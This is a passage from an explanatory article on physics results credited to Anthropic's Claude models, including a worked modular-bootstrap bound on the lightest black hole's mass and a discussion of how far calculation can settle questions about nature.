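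It is less clear which model did the work. EconoTimes notes that the preprint of 7 November names only an internal Claude research model, while Anthropic's announcement two days later credited Fable 5.2, which customers could use. If the model used was not the one on sale, outsiders cannot test the claim by trying similar problems themselves, as von Hippel expected them to do after the nine-loop result.

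### A limit on the lightest black hole

Anthropic's other November result is an exact bound on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified model of gravity. The bound comes from the modular bootstrap, which uses a symmetry between high and low temperatures to constrain a theory. Such bounds usually apply to gravity with two dimensions of space and one of time.

A simple version shows how a symmetry can limit a mass. In suitable units, a state of energy $E$ contributes $e^{-\beta E}$ to a sum $Z(\beta)$, where $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature. The symmetry requires $Z(\beta)=Z(4\pi^2/\beta)$. Expanding around the midpoint, $\beta=2\pi$, and writing $x=2\pi E$ gives two equations:

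$$\sum x\,e^{-x}=0,\qquad \sum (x^3-3x^2)\,e^{-x}=0$$

Both sums run over all states. Empty space has the lowest energy, $E=-c/12$, where the number $c$ is large when gravity is weak. One can add a multiple of the first equation to the second so that empty space drops out. With $x_0=-\pi c/6$ as the value of $x$ for empty space, the result is

$$\sum x\,(x-x_0)\,(x-3+x_0)\,e^{-x}=0$$

Every other state has $x$ greater than $x_0$, so its term is negative only if $x$ lies between 0 and $3-x_0$. The terms can't add up to zero if they are all positive, so at least one state must lie in that range. States with positive energy are black holes in this kind of gravity. Some black hole must therefore have an energy of at most

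$$E=\frac{c}{12}+\frac{3}{2\pi}$$

Simeon Hellerman published a very similar bound in 2009. Adding more equations gives stronger bounds, but physicists have often had to search for the best combination numerically, so an exact bound is valuable. A reader can also check this type of argument without repeating the search, by confirming where the final expression is positive and negative.

The modular bootstrap was well established before Claude used it. But finding a combination that gives an exact answer is less mechanical than solving the equations of the amplitude bootstrap, because the possible combinations are unlimited.

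### What became of the nine-loop data

Amplitudes researchers have so far made little use of the nine-loop result. Even the October paper by Dixon and colleagues, which cites the result, does not depend on it.

Older results of this kind proved useful in unplanned ways. McLeod and colleagues call the bootstrapped amplitudes a rich data set in which physicists have discovered new symmetries, constraints and dualities. Their lecture notes, dated 28 October, include results only through eight loops. Specialists could search the nine-loop symbol for new rules about the endings of words, which would help with ten loops. Dixon's group could also train its transformers on the symbol. Both would take longer than the two months between the announcement and the end of November.

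A four-loop calculation of the four-gluon form factor may be more useful to theorists than a ten-loop amplitude, because it would test the proposed explanation of antipodal duality instead of only testing the duality again. That explanation depends on the form factor's self-duality. Beyond the symbol, Dixon and colleagues report only one explicit check of that self-duality, at two loops.

Neither of Anthropic's November results was on von Hippel's August list. BootLoops comes closest to the remaining items, because it is a public toolkit for the kind of complicated functions that appear in gravitational-wave integrals. But going one loop beyond the state of the art would require many such integrals and the amplitude that contains them.

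A better program for integrals would speed up only the last stage of the seven-loop N=8 supergravity calculation, which comes after physicists have found a usable form of the amplitude.

### What calculation can't settle

Some physicists object to any headline that says AI has solved a problem in fundamental physics. An essay on Science 2.0, by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, argues that neither a computer nor a theorist with a pencil can settle a question about nature. Unlike mathematicians, who can prove a theorem about any consistent world, physicists have to describe the one that exists, and many consistent theories have failed experimental tests.

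The essay also separates predictions from explanations of known results. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. It then predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount. Observers tested this prediction during the eclipse of 1919. If an AI model explains a known measurement, the measurement may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tried many theories and published the one that fitted. A better test would be a numerical prediction that someone records publicly before the experiment.

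This argument does not apply to the nine-loop amplitude, the value of $b$ or the mass bound. These results concern theories that nobody claims describe nature, and they would be just as correct if every experiment contradicted string theory. Fifteen of Schwartz's integrals had published answers that could have been in Claude's training data, but the thirty-digit test is valid wherever a formula came from. The other fifteen had no published answers.

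The objection does apply to anyone who reads the black-hole results as progress towards the true theory of quantum gravity. Claude's value for $b$ supports the idea that a theory without gravity can reproduce the behaviour of black holes in anti-de Sitter space. But the universe is not anti-de Sitter space, and physicists have no measurement yet that shows which theory of quantum gravity is right. Craig's paper is more closely tied to the real world, since experimenters have tested the Standard Model thoroughly, but it concerns how to define that theory and predicts nothing new. Schwartz's integrals for W bosons are the most likely of these results to be used in an experimental test. Once theorists have built them into a complete prediction, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider can compare it with their collision data, and a mismatch would count against the Standard Model rather than against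 Claude's integrals.
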